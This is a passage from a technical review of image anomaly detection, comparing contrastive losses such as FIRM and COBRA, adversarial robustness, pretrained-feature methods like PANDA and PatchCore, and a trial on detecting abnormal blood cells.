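| FIRM | A₂, B₁, B₂ | All outlier views | R₂ | S₁, S₂ and all normal views |

Suppose two views of one image have a similarity of 0.9, normal images have a similarity of 0 to the outliers, and the temperature is 0.5. The loss for A₁ then depends on how similar A and B are.

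| Similarity of A and B | Ordinary loss | Supervised contrastive loss and FIRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Moving B away from A lowers the ordinary loss and raises FIRM's. Only changes within a column are meaningful, because the loss for a view with three positives can't fall below log 3, or about 1.10.

The same numbers apply to R₁ if S replaces B, except that FIRM now belongs in the column for the ordinary loss. FIRM therefore keeps R and S apart, while the supervised contrastive loss draws them together. Lunardi and colleagues argue that synthetic outliers are too varied to form one group, just as a scratch and a missing part have little in common. A network can also make the supervised contrastive loss very low by checking only whether an image is upright, which doesn't help it detect an upright dog among cats.

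### Results on object classes

Lunardi and colleagues compared FIRM with other contrastive losses, keeping the rotated copies fixed and changing only the set of positives. They scored each image by its similarity to the nearest training image.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 92.2 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 86.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 58.2 |
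| One group per rotation | 92.5 | 85.9 | 96.6 | 89.2 |
| FIRM | 93.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 90.4 |

The supervised contrastive loss nearly fails on cats and dogs, scoring 58.2%. On CIFAR-10, birds and cats account for three quarters of the gap between it and the ordinary loss. It scores 65.6% on birds and 62.0% on cats, compared with 89.0% and 81.7% for the ordinary loss, but is only one point behind on cars. Giving each rotation its own group avoids the problem, but this requires outliers labelled by type, and randomly pasted patches have no such labels.

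FIRM's gain over the ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 is 1.2 points, and even that depends on how many neighbours the score uses. When Lunardi and colleagues used the five nearest training images instead of one, the result with the ordinary loss rose to 93.0%, while FIRM's stayed at 93.4%. The gap shrank to 0.2 points on the CIFAR-100 superclasses but remained at 2.3 points on cats and dogs. A single neighbour is probably unreliable when the normal features are scattered, and using five partly compensates for this.

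FIRM's headline AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 95.4%. This result uses averaging over four rotations and ten crops of each test image, as CSI's 94.3% does, and multiplies the similarity by the length of the feature vector. Averaging alone raises FIRM's AUROC from 93.4% to 95.3%, but raises the ordinary loss's only from 93.0% to 93.2%. The new loss therefore improves AUROC by 0.4 to 2.1 points on this dataset, depending on how the detector scores an image. On Fashion-MNIST and on cats and dogs, averaging slightly lowered FIRM's AUROC, and the headline figures there leave it out. Choosing whether to average requires outliers to test on, though the choice changes AUROC by less than half a point on those two datasets.

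FIRM also trains more steadily. On CIFAR-10, the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average AUROC over training, was 91.9% for FIRM, 89.2% for the ordinary loss and 64.3% for the supervised contrastive loss. FIRM levelled off after about 400 of the 2,000 passes through the data. Steady training is useful because a builder without outliers to test on can't see when a detector has started to get worse.

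Pulling normal images together hurts detection when the synthetic outliers look like normal images. A rotated aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane in flight, and FIRM scores 89.7% on planes against 90.8% for the ordinary loss. Lunardi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between rotated and normal images, which they think the larger set of positives makes worse. Among the CIFAR-100 superclasses, the AUROC for insects falls from 87.2% to 77.8%, perhaps for the same reason, since many insect photographs have no obvious right way up. The AUROC for household furniture, which has a clear upright position, rises from 82.2% to 92.4%.

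FIRM's lead over the ordinary loss grows to 5.7 points when photographs from outside the normal data replace the rotated copies. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary loss reaches 91.7%, slightly less than with rotations, while the supervised contrastive loss reaches 95.5% and FIRM 97.4%. Tack and colleagues attributed CSI's poor results with outside images to the loss pushing those images apart. FIRM also pushes them apart, so the poor results more likely came from pushing the normal images apart. However, these detectors no longer learn from normal examples alone, and the outside photographs come from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, with overlapping images removed.

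### An earlier version of the same rule

FIRM uses exactly the same sets of positives and negatives as *Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation for Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which came out two years earlier. Lunardi and colleagues cite that work but leave it out of their result tables.

The earlier method, UniCon-HA, adds a weight to each view that grows with the view's average similarity to the other normal views. This reduces the influence of random crops that show only background, which would distort the cluster if pulled toward the other normal images. UniCon-HA also applies the loss at several depths of the network, with mild augmentations for the early layers and strong ones for the late layers.

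UniCon-HA scores 95.4% on CIFAR-10, the same as FIRM's headline figure, and 92.4% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, compared with FIRM's 91.0%. Wang and colleagues got most of their gain on CIFAR-10 by pulling the normal images together at the last stage of the network, which raised the score from 92.4% with ordinary contrastive training on rotated copies to 94.8%. The weights and the extra depths added only 0.6 points. The 2.4-point gain from the first step is close to the 2.1 points that FIRM gains with test-time averaging.

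Their ablation also helps explain CSI. Adding CSI's rotation classifier to ordinary contrastive training raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 94.3%. The classifier no longer helped once the loss pulled normal images together, with an AUROC of 94.6% with it and 94.8% without it. This suggests that the classifier had helped mainly by pulling normal images together, which the new loss does directly.

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to all of CIFAR-10 without labels, and the mean AUROC over seven sets of outliers rose from 89.4% to 93.0%, even though the rule pulls images of different classes, such as frogs and trucks, toward each other. Losing some of the differences between normal classes may not matter much, because a detector only has to separate normal images from outliers.

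### Defects on MVTec AD

Class collision should be most harmful on MVTec AD, where the normal images in each category are nearly alike. In a second comparison, Lunardi and colleagues trained on whole images and used NSA's blended patches as synthetic outliers. FIRM scored 95.0%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary contrastive loss and 84.3% for the supervised contrastive loss.

FIRM's lead of 5.0 points is larger than on CIFAR-10, but nearly two thirds of it comes from screws, capsules and hazelnuts. On screws, the ordinary loss scores 72.7% and varies by more than ten points between runs, the supervised contrastive loss scores 39.8%, and FIRM scores 96.7%. The supervised contrastive loss beats FIRM on pills and on wood, where it leads by nine points.

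A better loss doesn't make up for unsuitable synthetic outliers. UniCon-HA, trained on small patches of MVTec AD with rotated copies as outliers, reached 89.8%, which is 3.3 points above DROC but well below CutPaste, which has no contrastive loss. NSA's own detector, which learns to mark altered pixels, scored 97.2% with blended patches, better than FIRM did on whole images.

Lunardi and colleagues' main result on this dataset comes from a much more elaborate system:

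1. A diffusion process, which generates images by gradually removing noise, creates more realistic synthetic defects of adjustable strength.
2. A mask separates the object from its background, so that defects appear only on the object. The thresholds for making the mask differ between categories.
3. The network trains on small crops. Two overlapping crops of one image serve as its two views.
4. The crops measure between 16 and 64 pixels on a side in training, with a size chosen for each category.
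5. At test time, the detector compares crops of 32 by 32 pixels with stored crops from the normal images, and the most abnormal crop decides the score of the whole image.

| Detector | Synthetic outliers | Image AUROC (%) | Pixel AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste, three-way | Pasted patches and scars | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| NSA | Blended patches | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| DRÆM | Foreign textures | 98.0 | 97.3 |
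| PatchCore | None | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| FIRM on whole images | Blended patches | 95.0 | – |
| FIRM on crops | Diffusion-made defects | 99.2 | 98.1 |

PatchCore compares parts of an image with stored features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. FIRM matches its performance with a ResNet-18 and a loss that needs no labels, which is an achievement for a contrastive method. The 0.2-point difference between them is no larger than the standard deviation of FIRM's runs.

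FIRM's 4.0-point lead over CutPaste is weak evidence that its loss is better. FIRM scored 95.0% on whole images, slightly below CutPaste, and reached 99.2% when crops, masks and diffusion-made defects were all added at once. Running the ordinary contrastive loss with the same additions would show how much FIRM's loss contributes, but the published comparison of losses covers only whole images. FIRM's masks and crop sizes also vary by category, unlike CutPaste's settings. A factory with a new product would have to choose them again, and could not check the choice without defective items.

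### Small deliberate changes to the input

All of these results come from unaltered test images, but someone can also change an image slightly to slip an outlier past a detector. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes worsen detection. Their simulated attacker knows the network's weights but may change each pixel by no more than 4 of 255 brightness levels in small images, or 2 in larger ones. Within that limit, the attacker makes normal images look abnormal and outliers look normal.

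| Detector | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MVTec AD, unaltered | MVTec AD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3 | 10.6 | 63.8 | 4.6 |
| PatchCore | 68.3 | 3.9 | 99.1 | 7.2 |
| ZARND | 89.7 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| COBRA, ordinary training | 94.3 | 1.7 | 95.2 | 5.8 |
| COBRA, adversarial training | 83.7 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 75.1 |

Under attack, CSI scores 10.6%, which means it ranks nearly nine in ten pairs of normal and anomalous examples in the wrong order. Neither contrastive features nor PatchCore's pretrained features protect against the attack.

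The usual defence is adversarial training, which finds the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network on the changed images too. A one-class detector has no outliers to change, so it never learns to recognise altered ones. Mirzaei and colleagues' method, COBRA, creates synthetic outliers for this training by applying at least two harsh transformations to a normal image, drawn from a pool that includes rotation, CutPaste and heavy blur. If a separate model of the normal data finds that the result still looks normal, COBRA rejects it and repeats the process.

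Its loss gives special weight to what Mirzaei and colleagues call an opposite pair, a normal image and its own altered copy. If i° is the altered copy of the image behind view i, the loss for view i is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}z_{i^{+}}/\tau)-\exp(z_i^{\top}z_{i^{\circ}}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in B\setminus\{i\}}\exp(z_i^{\top}z_a/\tau)}.$$

In the batch of four images, where R is the altered copy of A, if B and R both have a similarity of 0.5 to A, moving either of them to 0 lowers the ordinary loss for A₁ by 0.20. Under COBRA's loss, moving B still lowers it by 0.20, but moving R lowers it by 0.62. COBRA therefore keeps class collision but outweighs it by rewarding separation from the altered copy more, while FIRM removes class collision among the normal images. COBRA's formula is undefined whenever the altered copy is at least as similar to A₁ as A₁'s own second view is, so any working version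 must avoid that case.

COBRA adds a classifier that separates normal images from synthetic outliers during training. At test time, COBRA uses nearest-neighbour similarity, so it still has two stages. The next table gives mean AUROC over MVTec AD, ImageNet-30, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. All results in it use adversarial training and the same synthetic outliers.

| Training loss | Unaltered | Attacked |
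|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary contrastive | 75.2 | 60.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.4 | 60.9 |
| COBRA's contrastive loss | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| COBRA's contrastive loss and classifier | 87.7 | 71.0 |

The revised contrastive loss raises the score under attack by about seven points. Adversarial training has a much larger effect, since COBRA drops to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 without it. Using the supervised contrastive loss to pull normal images together helps on unaltered images but not on attacked ones. This comparison doesn't include FIRM's rule, so its effect on robustness is unknown.

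The choice of synthetic outliers also matters more than the loss. When Mirzaei and colleagues gave COBRA only rotated copies as outliers, its AUROC on attacked MVTec AD images was 12.9%, compared with 70.8% for CutPaste and 75.1% for the full pool. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, rotation did better than CutPaste, with 60.7% against 53.8%. The order also reverses between the two datasets when there is no attacker.

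### The cost of robustness

Adversarial training makes COBRA worse on unattacked images. Its mean AUROC over ten datasets is 84.1%, compared with 90.7% without adversarial training. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, it falls from 93.7% to 76.9%. With all of CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, adversarially trained COBRA scores 48.7%, which is no better than guessing.

COBRA's AUROC of 89.1% on MVTec AD means many false alarms in a factory. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of defects, COBRA also flags 18.5% of defect-free items, or 36.8% under attack. Training on this dataset takes 95 hours instead of nine, but scoring an image still takes about four milliseconds.

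The protection also weakens quickly as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. On MVTec AD, COBRA's AUROC falls from 75.1% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels to 56.1% for 4 and 34.2% for 8. Attackers who cannot see inside the network do less harm, leaving the AUROC at 83.4% on the same dataset.

Some of the published figures need caution. Under attack, COBRA's AUROC rises from 60.7% to 84.9% on carpets and from 39.9% to 99.3% on the handwritten digit 1. A competent attacker could leave the images alone, so an attack should never improve the score. In each case, either the attack failed or one of the numbers is wrong.

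*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) drops the contrastive loss. It places synthetic defects on the object and trains a vision transformer to locate them. The method again uses adversarial training, along with a penalty that makes the network use more of the image at once. PatchGuard scores 88.1% on unaltered MVTec AD images and 71.1% when the attacker may change each pixel by 8 levels, more than twice COBRA's score at that attack strength.

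Nafez and colleagues also trained older detectors adversarially. PatchCore's AUROC under attack rose only to 14.3% and DRÆM's to 19.2%. DRÆM already trains with synthetic defects, so a lack of outliers can't be the only reason these detectors are fragile. PatchGuard still reached 60.3% when CutPaste patches replaced its own synthetic defects, which suggests that its network and training task account for most of the difference.

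Large pretrained networks may reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), a detector built on such networks scores 97.7% on unaltered MVTec AD images, almost ten points more than PatchGuard. Under the strongest attack in that study, also limited to 8 levels, its score falls to 67.1%. This is four points below PatchGuard, but the attack was tailored to the newer detector, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in robustness.

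## Comparison with features pretrained on large outside datasets

Instead of training an encoder on the normal examples, a detector can use a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Such networks are free to download. The detector stores the network's features for the normal images, then scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored features or with a Gaussian fitted to them. The first stage then needs no training, but the detector no longer learns from normal examples alone.

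### Borrowed features on object classes

DROC scored 92.5% in the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10. Earlier the same year, *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) had reached the same score with untuned ImageNet features. Its detector, DN2, scores an image by its average squared distance to the closest training images, and two neighbours usually worked best. In the DROC experiments, the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored only 80.0%, which made the argument for learning from the normal class itself look stronger than it does beside the DN2 result.

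Image size probably explains most of the gap. The DROC experiments used CIFAR-10 images at 32 by 32 pixels and shrank the cat and dog photographs to 64 by 64, while DN2 enlarged small images to 224 by 224, the usual input size for ImageNet networks. On the cat and dog photographs, ImageNet features scored 74.5% in the DROC experiments and 97.5% in the DN2 experiments. DN2 also used deeper networks, but Bergman and colleagues found that it worked well with 50 layers too.

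Later detectors adapt the pretrained features to the normal images. The table gives one-vs-rest results, and DN2's scores come from the later *PANDA* paper.

| Detector | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROC, from scratch | ResNet-18 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| CSI, from scratch | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 86.3 |
| DN2, untuned | Large ResNet | 92.5 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
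| PANDA | ResNet-152 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | ResNet-152 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 99.3 |

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, start from ImageNet weights and train with Deep SVDD's objective, which pulls all normal features toward a fixed centre c. The features improve at first and then collapse. One remedy is to stop after a fixed number of updates. Another is to save several versions of the network during training and score each test image with the version that puts it farthest from the centre, relative to the average normal image. The main version of PANDA instead adds a penalty for changing important weights:

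$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{x}\|f(x)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2.$$

Here θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the ImageNet classification loss is to that weight. Weights that matter for recognising photographs therefore stay close to their original values, while others can move more freely.

The choice of remedy matters most on cats against dogs, where the untuned features scored 96.0%. Stopping after a fixed number of updates lowered this to 91.9%, while the penalty raised it to 97.3%.

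Pretraining does not help every detector. When Reiss and colleagues started a rotation-prediction detector from ImageNet weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. Such a detector relies on the network failing to recognise the rotation of outliers, but pretraining raised its accuracy on rotated outliers from 51.6% to 61.3%, while its accuracy on normal images fell slightly. A network trained only on deer might use antlers to tell which way is up, but a pretrained one can use the sky, which works equally well for horses. The AUROC of CSI, whose score includes a rotation classifier, also fell, from 94.3% to 89.5%.

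### The mean-shifted contrastive loss

Reiss and Hoshen found that plain contrastive training spreads ImageNet features out and makes detection worse. The features of normal images start so close together on the sphere that spreading them out quickly lowers the loss, and this happens before the network learns to give two views of an image more similar features.

Reiss and Hoshen's remedy is to measure angles from the mean of the normal features. If f₀ is the network before fine-tuning, they compute that mean once and subtract it from every feature vector:

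$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_0(x_i)}{\|f_0(x_i)\|},\qquad u(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}-c.$$

The contrastive loss keeps its usual form but uses the cosine similarities of these shifted vectors.

Four normal images might have features that lie 10 degrees from the north pole of a globe, evenly spaced around it. Measured from the centre of the globe, their similarities to each other are between 0.94 and 0.97, so the ordinary loss would push them apart. Their mean lies just below the pole. Measured from there, neighbouring features are at right angles (similarity 0) and opposite ones point in opposite directions (similarity −1). The features already look well spread, so training can focus on bringing the two views of each image together. Training can also push two features apart around the mean without moving either away from it.

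With a ResNet-152, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 97.2%, compared with 92.5% for DN2. Most of this gain needs no training, since replacing DN2's Euclidean distance with an angular one raises its score to 95.8%. The length of a feature vector helps CSI, but in an ImageNet classifier it mainly reflects the network's confidence in its predicted class. It did not separate normal images from outliers in Reiss and Hoshen's test.

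The size of the network accounts for another part of the lead. With a ResNet-18, the mean-shifted loss scores 94.8% on CIFAR-10, only half a point above CSI. CSI did not improve with a larger network, scoring 94.3% with 18, 50 and 152 layers. Outside data help more when normal images are scarce. With 200 training images from CIFAR-10, CSI scores 81.3%, while the mean-shifted loss scores 93.1% with a ResNet-18 and 96.5% with a ResNet-152.

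The new loss brings no improvement when training starts from random weights, because the mean of an untrained network's features reflects little of what normal images have in common. It also delays collapse but doesn't prevent it, so Reiss and Hoshen stop training after 20 or 25 passes through the data. And it cannot separate outliers that the network barely distinguishes from normal images. In *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021), a study of ear examinations, normal and abnormal images still had similar features after mean-shifted training.

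### PatchCore: a memory of normal parts

Pretrained features do much worse on defects when one vector describes the whole image. On MVTec AD, DN2 scores 86.5% and the mean-shifted loss 87.2%, compared with 95.2% for CutPaste trained from scratch. If a defect affects eight of 784 positions in an image, averaging over all positions reduces its effect to about 1% of its size at each affected position.

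Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, avoid this dilution by comparing small parts of images. Their detector, PatchCore, keeps the pretrained network frozen and works as follows:

1. Pass every normal image through the network and take the outputs of two middle blocks. The last block is too specialised to ImageNet's classes and has lost fine detail.
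2. Average the features at each position with those of the eight positions around it, so that each vector also reflects its surroundings.
3. Enlarge the coarser of the two feature maps to match the finer one, and combine them into one vector per position.
4. Store the vectors from all the normal images in a memory bank.
5. Shrink the bank by repeatedly selecting the vector farthest from those already selected, until it has reached the desired size.
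6. Describe the parts of a new image in the same way and measure the distance from each to its nearest match in the bank.

The largest of these distances determines the score of the image:

$$s^{*}(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\ \min_{m\in M}\ \|p-m\|,$$

where P(x) contains the patch vectors of the new image and M is the memory bank. PatchCore then adjusts this value, raising it when the closest stored vector is itself unusual among the normal ones. The distances at all positions together form a map of the defect.

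According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 28 × 28 = 784 vectors, so a typical category fills the bank with about 200,000. The selection in step 5 protects rare but normal features. If the stored values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and there is room for two, the procedure starts from 0 and adds 5. A random pair would omit 5 half the time, and the detector would then flag normal items that resemble it.

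With a quarter of the vectors in its memory bank, PatchCore reaches an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD. With 1% of them, it reaches 99.0% and takes 0.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 seconds for the full bank. An ensemble of three networks on larger images reaches 99.6%. At the best threshold, PatchCore misclassifies 42 of the 1,725 test images, although finding that threshold requires the test labels.

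PatchCore uses no synthetic outliers, and Roth and colleagues avoid augmentation because it requires knowing which changes leave an item normal. The builder still has to choose which network layers to use and the size of the neighbourhood. Roth and colleagues compared these settings on MVTec AD itself and switched to deeper layers for video of pedestrians. Whether to focus on small details or larger structures therefore still depends on what anomalies the builder expects.

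### CutPaste on a pretrained network

The two approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of EfficientNet-B4, another network pretrained on ImageNet. Without any tuning, this method scored 94.5% on MVTec AD, slightly below the 95.2% of CutPaste trained from scratch. Training the network further on the CutPaste task raised the score to 96.6%. On pills, the AUROC rose from 81.9% to 91.3%.

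Changing the layer raised the score as much as further training did. Features from an earlier layer, which Li and colleagues call level 7, scored 96.8% without further training and 97.1% with it. Further training lowered the score on screws from 92.0% to 86.6%, but raised scores on the other 14 categories by about 0.7 points on average.

| Detector, on MVTec AD | Outside data | Trained on normal images | Image AUROC (%) |
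|---|---|---|---|
| DN2, whole images | Yes | No | 86.5 |
| CutPaste, three-way | No | Yes | 95.2 |
| EfficientNet, final features | Yes | No | 94.5 |
| EfficientNet, final features, with CutPaste | Yes | Yes | 96.6 |
| EfficientNet, level 7 | Yes | No | 96.8 |
| EfficientNet, level 7, with CutPaste | Yes | Yes | 97.1 |
| PatchCore | Yes | No | 99.1 |

DN2 and the untuned EfficientNet both represent a whole image as one vector, but their scores differ by eight points. They use different networks, but the gap may also arise because the Gaussian divides by the variance and DN2's distance does not.

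### What the outside images contribute

Pretraining on outside images gives a detector an advantage that its AUROC does not show. ImageNet's classes include many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. When a detector uses ImageNet features to flag dogs among cats, its one-class classifier has not been trained on dogs, but its encoder has already learned from labels to tell the two apart. CIFAR-10's cars, trucks, ships and birds also overlap with ImageNet's classes. High scores on these datasets are still useful to someone whose outliers are everyday objects, but they are weak evidence of how well the detector would flag things the network has never seen.

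The labels are not essential. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used DINO, a network trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. Its untuned features scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10, and further training on the normal images with DINO's own loss raised this to 98.4%.

Pretraining on outside photographs is also not enough without a suitable training task. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and its features scored only 78.1% in the same test, well below those of DROC trained on 5,000 small images. Images with the most similar features tend to share colours more than content. A masked autoencoder classifies images very well after fine-tuning with labels, so good classification does not guarantee good outlier detection.

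Testing on images unlike those used for pretraining reduces the problem of overlapping classes. On DIOR, a set of aerial photographs, the mean-shifted loss scores 97.5% with a ResNet-18 and CSI scores 78.5%. On microscope images of white blood cells, DN2 scores 87.4% and rotation prediction scores 57.7%. But neither kind of image has a natural upright position, so a detector trained on rotations is a weak baseline.

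The *PANDA* paper concludes that pretrained features beat self-supervised ones on all its datasets, including MVTec AD. On MVTec AD, that holds for the rotation detector in its comparison, which scores 65.5%, but CutPaste, a later self-supervised method, beats the same pretrained features by almost nine points. CutPaste's training task suits small defects, so the choice of task can matter more than pretraining on a million outside images.

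### Features that describe too much

A rich set of features can also respond to differences that don't matter to the user. The 2022 paper gives the example of two companies that look for anomalies in pictures of cars. One wants to find new car models and the other unusual driving. Each would count the other's anomalies as false alarms, and a pretrained network is trained without information about which company will use it.

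Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, show how irrelevant features weaken a detector. In their model, normal examples have d independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An outlier differs only in that its first feature is shifted by Δ. The detector measures the distance from the mean over all d features, so random variation in the other d − 1 hides the shift. For large d, the AUROC is approximately

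$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{d+\Delta^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With Δ = 4, the AUROC is 99.5% if the detector uses the relevant feature alone. It is about 77% with 100 features and 57% with 2,048. A Gaussian score cannot repair this, because the irrelevant features vary just as much as the relevant one.

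Reiss and colleagues treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and the others as outliers. They scored the features by nearest neighbours, then trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled outliers to see what information the features contained.

| Attribute that differs | CSI, neighbours | CSI, with labels | DINO, neighbours | DINO, with labels |
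|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's identity | 83.2 | 85.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 53.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 50.2 | 80.9 | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Height from which a car is seen | 69.8 | 88.2 | 77.4 | 83.7 |

DINO's features contain a good deal of information about facial expression, but the nearest-neighbour score hardly uses it. Photographs of two different people smiling may be farther apart than photographs of one person with different expressions. CSI's features contain less information about expression than DINO's.

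Training from scratch therefore does not solve this problem by itself. In the table, DINO beats CSI on every attribute when neither has labels. CSI does better in one harder test, where the normal data contains cars seen from several heights. It scores 67.6%, while the three detectors based on ImageNet features score between 51.8% and 59.2%.

Training the network to focus on the relevant attribute helps more. In a test with several normal expressions, training a pretrained network on labels for those expressions gave 70.8%, compared with 54.8% for the best detector without such labels. Labels for the person's identity gave only 55.3%. View augmentations can have a similar effect without labels, as long as they do not hide the attribute that reveals the outlier.

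Backgrounds are a common source of irrelevant variation. In the 2022 paper, the normal images were everyday scenes with vehicles other than bicycles, and the outliers were scenes with bicycles. DINO scored 61.5% on the full photographs and 73.4% when the researchers cropped them to the vehicle.

### Recent defect benchmarks

MVTec AD scores can no longer reliably distinguish the best detectors, because FIRM reaches 99.2% and the PatchCore ensemble reaches 99.6%, leaving less than half a point to gain. PatchCore is still used. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* builds on it to make a detector whose memory bank people can correct.

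Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Real-IAD (2024) contains about 150,000 photographs of 30 kinds of object, taken from several angles. MVTec AD 2 (2025) has more than 8,000 images in eight categories, with transparent and overlapping objects, tiny defects and changes in lighting. When it was released, the leading detectors averaged less than 60% on a measure of how well they outline defects at low false-alarm rates. That measure is much stricter than image-level AUROC, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 99% on the older set.

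### When to train from scratch

The case for training from scratch is clearest when no good pretrained network exists for the data. Reiss and colleagues name this as the main limitation of PANDA, and Roth and colleagues say that PatchCore depends on how well its pretrained features transfer. A factory that records vibrations or an unusual kind of scan may not find a suitable pretrained network.

Even there, self-supervised training may not be the best choice. On tabular data, Reiss and colleagues found that nearest neighbours on the raw data averaged 90.2%, slightly better than the 89.4% with contrastive features. On three-dimensional scans of objects, a handcrafted description of surface shape located defects better than learned features did. Combining it with features of the colour image gave an image-level AUROC of 86.5%. These simpler options should be tested on such data before training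 an encoder.

Training from scratch also makes sense when the builder knows which faults to expect and can imitate them, as CutPaste does for small defects, or when the detector must run on a small network. It may be the only option if a licence or a regulator rules out networks whose training images nobody can inspect. For ordinary photographs with few normal examples, pretrained features gave better results and take much less effort to try.

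## Trials on cancer cells, machine signals and text

Detectors trained only on normal examples are well suited to cancer screening under the microscope. A cervical smear may hold 100,000 to 300,000 cells, of which often only 10 to 20 are malignant, according to *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026). A hospital usually knows which patients had cancer, but labelling every cell on their slides would take far too long. Slides from healthy patients supply large numbers of normal cells without that labelling.

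Chatterjee and colleagues trained DROC and Deep SVDD on normal cells of this kind. They then counted the abnormal cells among the 400 that each method ranked most suspicious, a number an expert could realistically review.

### The cells and the rival methods

Most of the numbers come from a public collection of bone marrow cells that experts sorted into 21 types. Chatterjee and colleagues treated lymphocytes, a common white blood cell, as normal and pooled seven rare types as abnormal. The pool includes hairy cells, which are a sign of leukaemia, but a third of its test cells are basophils, an ordinary white blood cell. The test therefore measures detection of rare cell types more than detection of cancer.

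To imitate slides, they divided 18,369 lymphocytes into ten equal groups. They kept five groups normal and used the 9,185 cells in them to train the one-class methods. They added between 5 and 910 abnormal cells in total to the other five groups, giving a witness rate (the share of abnormal cells in those groups) of 0.05% to 9%.

Three rival methods also learned from the mixed groups:

- A classifier trained with the correct label for every cell. It serves as a reference, since such labels rarely exist in practice.
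- A classifier trained with slide labels. It treats every cell from a mixed group as abnormal, although most of them are normal.
- ItS2CLR, which also starts from slide labels. It repeatedly picks the most and least suspicious cells in the mixed groups, gives them provisional labels and trains the encoder on these with a supervised contrastive loss.

### DROC with distorted cells

As Li and Sohn describe, DROC originally used rotated or mirrored copies of images, but a cell under the microscope has no upright position. Chatterjee and colleagues instead made the copies by cropping the centre of the image, changing its colours, bending it along a grid and stretching it unevenly. The loss pushes these distorted copies away from the normal cells. They trained a ResNet-18, discarded the projection head and fitted a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which could leave up to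 10% of the training cells outside its boundary.

The training loss differs from DROC's as well:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{augmented}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss, which brings back the full class collision that DROC was designed to reduce. The second term includes the distorted copies as negatives.

Chatterjee and colleagues gave Deep SVDD more help than DROC. They first trained its encoder as an autoencoder, then averaged the scores of several networks trained from different random seeds. They also scored each cell in several flipped or slightly rotated views and moved the original view's score 35% of the way towards the score of the most abnormal view, so a cell at distance 10 in its original view and 14 in its most abnormal view would score 11.4. DROC apparently had neither the extra networks nor the extra views.

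### Which method won at which witness rate

The test pool always contained the same 7,873 normal cells, while the number of abnormal ones fell with the witness rate. For witness rates below 9%, the results are averages over ten random draws of the abnormal cells. The third column gives the expected number of abnormal cells in a random sample of 400 cells.

| Witness rate | Abnormal cells in test | Random choice | Cell labels | Slide labels | ItS2CLR | Deep SVDD | DROC |
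|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 396 | 19 | 223 | 121 | 27 | 49 | 11 |
| 5% | 198 | 9.8 | 84.2 | 38.6 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 40 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.05% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

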